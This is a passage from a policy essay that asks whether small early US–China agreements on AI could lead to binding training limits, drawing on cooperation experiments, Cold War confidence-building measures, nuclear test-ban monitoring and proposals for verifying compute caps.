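The repeated dilemma also made transfer easier to find, because it contains a coordination problem inside a collaboration problem. When the same two people meet five times, they can settle into cooperating until near the end or into cheating throughout, and a shared precedent helps them settle on cooperation. In the final period, with no later rounds to protect, the share cooperating fell to 38 per cent. A precedent is therefore likely to help least with an AI agreement that has a decisive last stage.

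A second experiment used groups of three, which find it harder to coordinate than pairs. Only one of the seven groups that started with three players ended the coordination game with everyone picking seven. Camerer and Knez then formed four more groups by adding a newcomer to a successful pair and telling the newcomer how the pair had played. All four groups picked seven every time. When the prisoner's dilemma began, 11 of the 15 players from fully successful groups picked seven, compared with 4 of the 18 from the others. But the successful groups may have had more cooperative people to begin with, and the newcomer groups had also played for longer.

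The same doubt applies to an experiment by T. K. Ahn, Elinor Ostrom and others that Camerer and Knez describe. Players played eight coordination games and then a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Those who had seen eight good outcomes cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who had seen none. The result is striking because a single round offers no future reward for cooperating, but the experimenters did not decide which players would see good outcomes.

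Later results are mixed. Myung (2009), in *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, found that competition improved coordination, and that better-coordinated groups went on to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma. Other experimenters have found that efficient play in one coordination game often carries over to another, although this is weak evidence about games in which players gain by cheating. In one later experiment, however, strangers switched between a repeated coordination game and a similar repeated prisoner's dilemma, and good play in the coordination game did not carry over. The players seem to have responded to the new payoffs instead of the precedent. Pairs who stay together, as in the study by Camerer and Knez, may be better at building on a shared history.

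If similarity does matter, it is an argument against the usual first steps on AI. A glossary and a cap on training computation have different payoffs, and different officials would probably negotiate them. A small limit would be much more like a large one. Camerer and Knez mention earlier work by Kenneth Bettenhausen and Keith Murnighan, who found that norms of cooperation carried over from one prisoner's dilemma to another. The two governments could, for example, pause one narrow type of training run for three months, let inspectors check a few data centres, and then repeat the exercise on a larger scale. But such a pause would already be a small version of a hard issue.

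### From students to governments

Experimenters decide how far the stakes rise, and the players only accept or refuse. Governments have to negotiate each increase, and they may get the pace wrong even when they agree. Camerer and Knez describe how Roberto Weber began with pairs in a coordination game and slowly added people until groups of twelve were playing well. When Weber let participants control the growth, they tended to add people far too quickly, and coordination collapsed. They did not seem to realise how suddenly coordination could fail or how hard it would be to restore.

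Players also see the result of each round within moments, whereas a government may learn of a breach only years later. If early cheating would go unnoticed, the exploiter's choice between cheating early and waiting for higher stakes changes considerably.

No laboratory can reproduce stakes like those of AI development. The average player in Beijing earned about three dollars, and a betrayed player could carry on in the next period with 20 new points. Nobody could win so completely that the others never played again. Andreoni and Samuelson explain their results partly by a taste for cooperation, which students can indulge for a few cents. Their players also cooperated more readily when less was at stake, so their behavior is a poor guide to what people would do when the stakes are high.

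A government also differs from a player in an experiment because its leaders change. After twelve periods, Ye and colleagues shuffled the groups and had everyone keep playing at the high stake. Players from the gradual groups initially trusted their new partners more, and 86 per cent of them contributed, compared with 74 per cent of the others. The difference disappeared by the next period because many of the new partners had not had the same good experience. A new American president, or new leadership in Beijing, could likewise inherit years of successful small agreements without the confidence those agreements gave the people who made them.

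## Confidence-building measures and the arms limits that followed or did not

The United States and the Soviet Union had far more at stake in the Cold War than students in a laboratory do, and they still signed many easy agreements and several binding limits on weapons. The easy agreements were mostly confidence-building measures, which supporters of similar agreements on AI often cite as precedents. In several cases the limits came later. That order alone is weak evidence that the measures helped, because easy agreements take less time to negotiate and would tend to come first even if they had no effect on the hard ones. The measures may have helped cause the limits, or something else, such as a crisis or a new leader, may have caused both.

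### How the measures are meant to work

Suppose that 30,000 Soviet soldiers gather near the West German border. NATO commanders have less reason to fear an attack if Moscow announced the exercise three weeks ago than if it announced nothing. In *East–West Confidence-Building*, Darilek (1998) describes the theory behind confidence-building measures, which is that openness reduces miscalculation and so makes an unwanted war less likely. He distinguishes five kinds of measures: exchanges of information, communication lines, notification, access for observers and inspectors, and constraints, which discourage or ban certain activities.

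Critics soon pointed out that an attacker could announce a military exercise and use it as cover for an invasion. Inspections reduce that danger because the attacker must either admit inspectors and risk discovery or refuse them and alert other countries.

In *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, Fisher (1998) distinguishes two meanings of confidence: certainty about what the other side's forces are doing, and trust, which was supposed to grow as the two sides got used to cooperating on minor military matters. A hotline can provide that certainty without building any trust.

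### Osgood's proposal and the moves of 1963

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin reducing tensions without an agreement, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The United States would announce a small concession, carry it out, and invite the Soviet Union to reciprocate. If the Soviet Union did, the next American step could carry more risk. If it did not, the United States should continue with low-risk steps for a considerable time, even if tensions rose elsewhere. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Osgood was optimistic because the two powers were already in the habit of responding to each other's moves, and the habit that drove the arms race might also reverse it.

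Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large enough to convince Moscow that something had changed. In Kydd's model these requirements conflict, because a low-risk step reveals little about a state's intentions. Osgood proposed taking larger risks as Moscow reciprocated.

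On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did the same. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline. Bunn adds to these steps the 1963 test ban and reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and in troops at the front in Central Europe. He concludes that the approach worked.

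It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had nothing planned beyond the speech. Bundy may not have known what Kennedy read, but he coordinated Kennedy's foreign policy, so Kennedy would probably have told him about a planned series of concessions.

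The moves are a poor test of Osgood's theory, though they could test it even if nobody had planned them. The Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, two months before Kennedy's speech, so it did not sign the hotline agreement in response. Kennedy also announced in the speech that Moscow had already agreed to test-ban talks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, which could explain why each was ready to make concessions whatever the other did.

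By autumn the exchange of concessions had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it as the "Kennedy experiment", noticed that the Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own. The United States then had to respond or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the pace. West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. The concessions ended before either side had given up anything it could not take back.

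### From the hotline to SALT I

The table lists the main agreements of the two Cold War sequences. The first four and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were between the United States and the Soviet Union. The others covered Europe as a whole.

| Signed | Agreement | Main contents | Limits weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | Direct link between Washington and Moscow | No |
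| September 1971 | Accidents agreement | Immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation; advance notice of some missile launches | No |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at sea | Rules against harassing ships and simulating attacks on them | No |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I | Restrictions on missile defences; five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers | Yes |
| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops; observers if the host invites them | No |
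| September 1986 | Stockholm Document | 42 days' notice of exercises with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; compulsory invitations to larger ones; up to three inspections a year in each country, with no right of refusal | No |
| December 1987 | INF treaty | Destruction of all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, with inspections | Yes |
| November 1990 | Treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE) | Ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | Yes |

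The missile crisis led fairly directly to the hotline, because messages between the governments had travelled far too slowly during the crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling how he handed telegrams to a messenger and prayed that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. Leaders later used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

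The hotline is much harder to connect with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced their first limits nine years later. It may have kept a crisis from becoming a war that would have ended any hope of talks, but nobody can check this. The accidents agreement came out of the SALT talks, which had begun in November 1969. The delegations could agree on warnings before they could agree on weapons limits, so an attempt at a hard agreement produced an easy one. The two navies negotiated the incidents-at-sea agreement separately, after a series of collisions and near misses. They signed it one day before SALT I, at the same summit, which was too late for it to have helped the missile talks much. Both agreements benefited from the improvement in relations known as détente.

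Satellites better explain the timing. In the 1950s Moscow would not admit foreign inspectors, and Washington would not accept limits it could not check. By the early 1970s each side could photograph the other's missile silos and submarine yards from orbit. SALT I froze what could be counted from orbit and banned interference with the satellites, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellite photographs did not show. Both countries had built the satellites to spy on each other, so their ability to check compliance did not depend on trust.

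Another explanation is that the Soviet Union had caught up. *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987*, a study from the College of William & Mary, suggests that military parity was a necessary condition for agreements. When the Soviet Union was behind, it kept arming while it negotiated, and its most common reason for negotiating seriously was the need to move resources into the civilian economy. It caught up with the United States in long-range missiles only around 1970. If parity was decisive, more friendly meetings in the 1960s would not have brought SALT I about any sooner. By the same reasoning, a deal on AI would be less likely while one country is clearly ahead, however well the countries' experts get on.

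### From Helsinki to the cuts in European forces

The Helsinki measures were about as easy to agree on as security measures get. They were voluntary, had no verification, and left some of their terms undefined. The superpowers had little enthusiasm for them. Neutral and non-aligned countries, which had no seat at the talks between the two alliances, insisted on them because they wanted more than declarations of principle.

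Governments had settled a much harder question before they promised in 1975 to announce military exercises. As Fisher points out, West Germany had signed treaties renouncing force with the Soviet Union and Poland, the four occupying powers had reached an agreement on Berlin in 1971, and both blocs had come to accept the borders left by the Second World War. The dispute most likely to start a war in Europe had already eased, so an account that begins in 1975 makes the sequence look more like an easy-first strategy than it was.

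The measures did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which staged large exercises near the Polish border in 1981 to intimidate Poland's reform movement. But the talks survived, and after the nuclear negotiations collapsed in late 1983, the Stockholm conference on confidence-building measures was the only East–West arms forum still working. Darilek counts this resilience as one of the main lessons of the European record, since it kept the two sides talking until relations improved.

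The best evidence that a confidence-building measure helped produce an arms limit is the progression from the Stockholm agreement to the INF treaty. At Stockholm in September 1986, the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections of its military exercises. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and the Soviet army found the inspection tolerable. That December, the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections of missile bases and a missile factory under the INF treaty. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, calls the Stockholm agreement on inspections one of the most important breakthroughs in US–Soviet relations and believes that such measures made formal arms control easier to negotiate.

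Gorbachev had offered on-site inspection of nuclear disarmament in January 1986, eight months before the Stockholm agreement. The Stockholm conference had made little progress in its first two years, and it succeeded after he changed the Soviet position on inspections. That change accounts for both the Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty. Stockholm probably made the INF inspections less frightening to his generals, but this is a smaller contribution than the order of the agreements suggests.

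There is even less reason to credit the measures with the CFE treaty. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cuts to their forces in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without agreeing on any, although the Helsinki measures were in force for most of that time. Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts at the United Nations in December 1988, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and negotiators finished the CFE treaty in about twenty months. Gorbachev's announcement was closer to Osgood's method than to the Helsinki measures, although it was far larger than the first step Osgood had in mind.

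Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the two earlier agreements and the treaty. He attributes the cuts mainly to the political revolutions, which he says had little to do with the agreements. Yet he also writes that the agreements helped to pave the way, and that he can hardly imagine force cuts coming first. His evidence fits the first judgement better. The order of events shows that the modest steps were easier, but it doesn't show that they helped bring about the treaty.

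In Darilek's account of the CFE treaty, some rules on behaviour proved harder to agree on than limits on weapons. NATO wanted the treaty to restrict large exercises and to put some tanks and artillery in monitored storage. Negotiators dropped these constraints and kept the cuts, partly because they were short of time and the Soviet threat was fading. Darilek also thinks that officials preferred having fewer forces to accepting restrictions on how they used them. A separate agreement, reached in Vienna the same month, included milder constraints, such as a limit of one exercise of over 40,000 troops in two years. A general might likewise find a rule about when AI software may fire a weapon harder to accept than a cap on the number of AI systems.

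### What the specialists concluded

Fisher lists three possibilities: the measures changed how the two sides saw each other, they helped along a change already under way, or they hardly mattered. She thinks nobody has established which is right.

The Canadian analyst James Macintosh defended a version of the middle answer. *Confidence building in the arms control process* (Macintosh 1996) sets out a "transformation view", in which the individual measures matter less than the process of working them out together. When conditions are supportive, that process can focus and amplify an improvement in relations, and new rules can then make the improvement last. On this view, the measures achieve nothing if relations are not already improving. The theory is hard to refute, because whenever measures fail, a defender can say that conditions were not supportive. It is also of limited use to diplomats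 unless they can recognise those conditions in advance.

Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little sign that the European measures convinced either side that the other meant well. Governments bargained over the terms like rivals, so the information they shared was incomplete. In 1989, for example, observers complained that Soviet units were taking part in exercises under special designations, which made the units harder to identify. The measures also shifted attention from what the other side intended to what it was capable of, and they could not adapt to new technology.

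In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, Marie-France Desjardins (1996) argues that enthusiasts have oversold the idea. She says the measures require the same effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing conflict and can fail just as easily, but produce far fewer substantial results. In a passage that Fisher quotes, she also complained that specialists had started to relabel all sorts of contacts between states as confidence-building. She thought the aim had drifted from military security to cooperation for its own sake, and she feared that governments would develop the process at the expense of security. If she is right about the effort, easy agreements take up more of diplomats' time than the easy-first argument allows.

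### Where limits did not follow

India and Pakistan have tried most of the Cold War measures. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. They also agreed to announce exercises involving more than 10,000 troops and to keep military aircraft away from the border. After both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests (2005) and nuclear accidents (2007). Neither has accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal, and both arsenals have grown.

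Krepon, writing before the 1998 tests, would call most of these steps conflict avoidance, which requires only that both governments want to prevent an accidental war. Real confidence-building requires leaders to take political risks, and he thought the dispute over Kashmir had left India and Pakistan stuck between the two stages. Officers in both countries valued the practical measures, but Pakistan postponed the gestures with the lowest stakes first. These were exchanges of military bands, joint mountaineering expeditions and naval sailing races, which its officials came to regard as cosmetic and politically damaging.

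Krepon also reports a fear in South Asia that talks on nuclear measures would lead step by step to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would mean giving up nuclear weapons. This is the watchfulness that Hoffmann attributes to governments. Krepon answers that leaders keep a veto at each stage. The veto should reassure them, but it also means that taking the small steps does not commit anyone to the large one.

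India also arms against China and would have been reluctant to accept a cap with Pakistan alone, so the case is an imperfect comparison with AI. Still, decades of technical cooperation without any arms limits count somewhat against premise 3. The measures were useful in other ways. In May 2025, after four days of fighting with missiles, drones and aircraft, senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged a ceasefire over their hotline.

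*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, notes that border agreements between India and China did not prevent the 2020 clashes in the Himalayas. But soldiers on both sides mostly kept to the agreed norm against using firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

Governments banned biological weapons first and added confidence-building measures later. The convention banning the weapons, opened for signature in 1972, had no means of checking who complied, so in 1986 its members agreed to exchange data every year. They declare their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and since 1991 also vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. In the first years of these exchanges, the Soviet Union submitted declarations that left out an enormous secret weapons programme.

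Negotiators then worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The data exchanges continued, but for most of the next two decades fewer than half of the members took part in any given year. Fifteen years of exchanges had not made inspection more acceptable to the United States, though nothing suggests that it rejected the protocol because it thought the exchanges were enough. The convention still has no verification system. AI resembles biology more than tank warfare in that the same laboratory or data centre can do both harmless and forbidden work, and it looks much the same from outside.

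Governments tried hotlines and voluntary norms for cyberattacks as well. Under a June 2013 agreement, the United States and Russia set up a hotline for serious cyber incidents. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that Western governments blame on Russia. In October 2016 the White House warned Moscow about interference in the American election through a channel that the 2013 agreement had opened. No binding limits on cyberweapons have followed.

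Horowitz and Scharre attribute the weak norms partly to a lack of agreement on basic definitions and partly to some countries not wanting any limits on what they do. The lack of agreement is a reason to work on AI terminology early, since a shared glossary would remove that obstacle. It would not make those countries willing to accept limits, and a government that wants to avoid limits can also delay them by arguing over definitions.

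### When nobody picks up

A communication channel works only if both governments are willing to talk. The United States and China set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a military one in 2008. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, American diplomats spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said this was because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

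That explanation suggests that the two governments disagree about what a hotline is for. American officials want one mainly for times when relations are bad. If Beijing treats contact as something the other side must earn, it will withdraw the channel when an accident is most dangerous. Chinese officials may also stay silent simply because they take a personal risk if they answer before the leadership has decided on a position. An AI failure that unfolds in minutes would leave no time to resolve either problem.

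China sometimes answers. Ruhl describes how American officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and reportedly used the military link to reassure it. He regards the failures as a reason to practise more, so that the two countries develop the habit of answering that Washington and Moscow formed after the missile crisis. Regular drills would take few resources and would show whether anyone answers. But drills cannot reproduce the fear that led Washington and Moscow to form that habit.

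### What proposals for AI borrow

Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules of the road for drones and other autonomous systems in disputed areas, similar to those the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972. They also suggest markings that show how autonomous a system is, zones that such systems must not enter, and common standards for testing military AI. They acknowledge that a broad code of conduct might undercut the momentum for wider cooperation, and that a state that cut back its own programmes because it believed its rivals were complying would be exposed if they cheated. They leave arms control outside the scope of their report and value the measures chiefly for preventing accidental war, a judgement the Cold War record supports.

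*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley organised for AI companies, academics and officials. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their risks, labels for AI-made content, joint exercises, and sharing of datasets and evaluations. Shoker and colleagues say such measures can start small and build into formal rules, which they think is especially useful where trust is low. They support this by citing an earlier article on AI measures rather than a case in which it happened. They concede that states rarely limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their rivals will do the same. They think cooperation is still possible because safety research is separate from performance research, so companies can share their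 safety work without sharing the rest. However, Bucknall and colleagues' findings on evaluations, described earlier, show that the two kinds of research overlap.

Ruhl's proposal follows the superpower sequence most closely. He would copy the 1971 accidents agreement, requiring each side to warn the other about AI incidents and perhaps to announce major training runs and new military systems. He likes the Cold War models partly because they would not immediately involve sensitive subjects such as chip exports.

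Notice of training runs, an AI equivalent of the Helsinki rule on military exercises, would be harder to check. An army cannot hide 25,000 soldiers and their tanks, and Darilek observes that neighbouring states would have learned of the exercises anyway from their own intelligence services, so they could compare each announcement with what they saw. A training run can look like the ordinary use of finished models, so a rival would have to trust the announcement until someone developed an AI equivalent of the Stockholm inspections. The government making the announcement might not even know about the runs unless companies had to report them. Ruhl points to an American order that required such reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

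Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that Cold War confidence-building measures are unlikely to succeed unless governments adapt them to current conditions. They stress that without combat experience states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war, and they hope dialogue would speed up the learning. This is a good reason to talk, but talks do not by themselves produce limits. The Cold War limits followed satellite surveillance that neither side could prevent, rough parity in missiles, a settlement of the borders in Europe and, at the end, the arrival of a Soviet leader who wanted to escape the arms race. The United States and China have no equivalent means of watching each other's AI training runs, and they remain at odds over Taiwan.

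A crisis could speed up agreement on AI. The hotline agreement came about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban about nine months after it, whereas the CFE treaty came fifteen years after the Helsinki Final Act. Diplomats could move so quickly in 1963 partly because governments had been discussing both ideas before the crisis. A government that expects a serious AI accident to change minds would benefit from having drafts ready, and a limit on training would take much longer to draft than a hotline agreement.

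## What early agreements leave behind besides trust

Early cooperation can help a later treaty even if both governments remain as suspicious as before. It can leave behind an agreed method of measurement, the instruments, people who know how to use them and the offices that employ those people. All of these remain useful when relations get worse. This is the practical capacity in premise 2.

The best-documented example is the detection of nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on a worldwide monitoring network, and by then scientists from rival countries had spent twenty years working on its main component.

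### The experts' first attempt

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Monitors have to detect the waves, work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, and locate it. They then have to decide whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion and, if it was an explosion, estimate its yield (the energy released, in kilotons of TNT). In 1958 they had data from only one fully contained underground test, and about ten earthquakes a day produced waves of a similar size.

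That July, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to design a monitoring system. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three plans. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The British suggested 160 to 170, enough to identify 90 per cent of events down to five kilotons. After seven weeks, both sides recommended a system based on the British plan. They did not settle whether a suspicious event would automatically bring inspectors, as the West wanted, or whether each country could veto a visit.

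The consensus lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the United States announced that new tests in Nevada indicated that the system's real threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than five. The Soviet side refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified. American scientists then presented a theory that a bomb exploded in a large cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, and Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a ban was working out how to evade one. A second group of experts met later that year but could not agree on a joint statement. Barth (1998) notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

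Technical talks became political once a treaty depended on their results. The agreed equipment list even gave one side an excuse to ignore new evidence. An AI testing standard that governments adopt too early could have the same effect.

The American pessimism turned out to be wrong. A US Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the number was about zero. They had learned to compare the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

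Cooperation between the rivals contributed little to this breakthrough. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. By 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million on research into detecting tests, partly because it wanted intelligence on Soviet weapons. According to Richards and Zavales, the biggest improvements came from monitoring real underground tests after 1963, not from the earlier negotiations. Those negotiations did help attract the money by exposing how little anyone knew. An attempt at a hard agreement had produced something useful that the easier work had not, as also happened when the SALT talks led to the accidents agreement.

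### Twenty years of preparation

Experts kept meeting in Geneva, but without a continuing programme of work. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recounts how two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left a 1973 session convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. According to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), governments had little or no interest in a comprehensive ban at the time, and the Group's research was not tied to political negotiations.

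Dahlman, who later chaired the Group, stresses in *How Can Science Support a Process* (2013) that governments regarded its work neither as a substitute for negotiations nor as a promise to begin them. The Group met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in national institutes built stations and tested equipment. By 1978 it had the basic design that the treaty's network still follows: more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process it.

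The Group then held three worldwide trials. In the first, held in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent basic readings over the weather services' telecommunications system, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them. The second, in 1991, added recordings of the waves themselves and showed that the final system should have one data centre instead of several. The last began in January 1995 and eventually involved 60 countries. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, report that the last trial's data centre near Washington had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

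The centre stayed open until the treaty's own organisation in Vienna could take over, and the United States donated the software. People also moved to the new organisation. Bernt Hokland, an analyst at the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, worked at the American centre for eight months in 1995 and later spent seven years as a lead analyst in Vienna. Many members of the Group also joined the Vienna organisation's staff or its working group on verification.

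The table shows which disputes the scientists had settled before treaty negotiations opened in January 1994, and who settled them.

| Question | Earlier positions | Answer | Main source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can monitors tell an explosion from an earthquake? | By the direction of the first ground movement, which proved unreliable | Compare interior and surface waves (1960s to early 1970s) | Mostly research funded by the United States |
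| How many stations? | 100 to 650 posts | About 50 main stations (1978), with others in reserve (after 1991) | The Group |
| How many data centres? | Three or four, in the first two trials | One (1991) | The Group |
| Were Soviet tests larger than allowed? | The United States suspected so | Largely resolved (1988) | A US–Soviet experiment and Norwegian measurements |
| When may inspectors visit? | Automatically, or subject to a veto | Not settled before the negotiations | Diplomats, in 1996 |

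The dispute over Soviet yields concerned a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. In 1988 each superpower let the other measure one of its explosions at the test site. The two yields were similar, but one Norwegian station recorded the Soviet explosion at magnitude 6.9 and the American one at 5.1, so the waves from the Soviet test were about 60 times as large. Measurements of a different type of wave, which gave more accurate yields, showed that the Soviet test was consistent with the limit. The two governments had disagreed partly because they lacked a reliable way to calculate a yield from a seismic signal.

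Measurement could not answer the question in the last row, unlike those in the other rows. Nearly four decades of improvements in seismology had reduced the number of suspicious events, but governments still had to decide how much access to allow. Under the final treaty, an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

### How much the preparation mattered

Diplomats used the Group's work. Their negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, directed them to take this work into account, and they finished the treaty in less than three years. But the strongest praise for the Group comes from its own members, who may overrate what it achieved. Dahlman was its chairman, Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary, and Console was a delegate.

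The treaty itself is a rough test of how much this preparation mattered. Besides seismic monitoring, its network detects sound waves in the ocean and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. In 1996 NORSAR described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the Group. The other three had had no comparable preparation, but the negotiators included them. The Group may have helped with these too, since Dahlman says that the seismic system served as a template. Even so, once governments wanted the treaty, they were willing to adopt methods that still needed years of development.

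The capacity to monitor tests did not create the wish for a treaty either. The basic design was ready in 1978, but negotiators did not start work until after the Cold War. The treaty has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The monitoring network works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Preparation did make the treaty quicker to write and easier to verify, which is valuable if the chance for an agreement is brief.

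### What a limit on training would need

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* illustrates what a limit on AI training would require. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². To enforce these rules, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what the chips were doing. Four requirements follow, and some early agreements would meet them much better than others.

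| A training limit needs | Early work that would help supply it | Early work that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of computation | Common rules for counting operations, tried out on real training runs | A general glossary |
| A register of chips | A trial count at a few data centres, checked against sales records | An incident channel |
| Inspection methods | Joint research on telling training from ordinary use, and mock inspections | Exchanges of test results |
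| Agreed capability tests | Several institutes testing the same model and comparing results | A statement on human control of weapons |

The unit of computation is harder to define than it sounds. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If the rules count both kinds of operation equally, a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the limit in about half the time with the same chips. The rules also have to say whether to count the computation an older model uses to write training material for a new one, and a glossary entry for "training" would not settle either question.

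The register and the inspectors would have to find small groups of chips as well as large ones. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs at 40 per cent of that rate, completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A thousand such chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 29 days, and ten would reach the 10²² threshold in the same time. A register that covered only the largest data centres would therefore miss many runs that the draft treaty is meant to monitor.

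After finding the chips, inspectors must also learn whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one, preferably without seeing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent approaches, which draw on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing. Some of the technology did not yet exist when the study appeared in 2025. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they have to confirm that a country has dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. Britain and Norway spent years practising this together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons. Two countries without leading AI companies could rehearse data-centre inspections in the same way, and Washington and Beijing could adopt the results later.

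Governments have made the most progress on capability tests. Members of the network of government AI safety institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models. The first, in 2024, showed that small differences in method could change the results. An exercise in 2025 extended the work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. These exercises resemble the Group's early trials. One large difference is that the Group's first worldwide trial had a data centre in Moscow, whereas China was not a founding member of the network.

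American and Chinese researchers have worked together outside government. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a glossary of AI terms that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published in 2024 and updated in January 2026. The essay calls such research groundwork for when political relations improve, but says there is no mechanism for bringing the definitions into the work of the American standards agency. Dahlman thinks the Group's formal link to the disarmament conference was important because it made governments more willing to pay for stations and trials. The glossary has no such link, so officials could easily start over without it.

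### A channel without a process

Each government also needs an office that can use these methods. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026 before the September summit, argues that neither government has one, and that authority rests with officials who cannot evaluate advanced models rather than with those who understand them. It says a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" when there are no agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions.

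The main source of American expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models under voluntary arrangements with the leading companies and has no power over the models' release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. China has no equivalent agency. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions, some of which test models. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks but cannot direct the ministries that oversee the industry.

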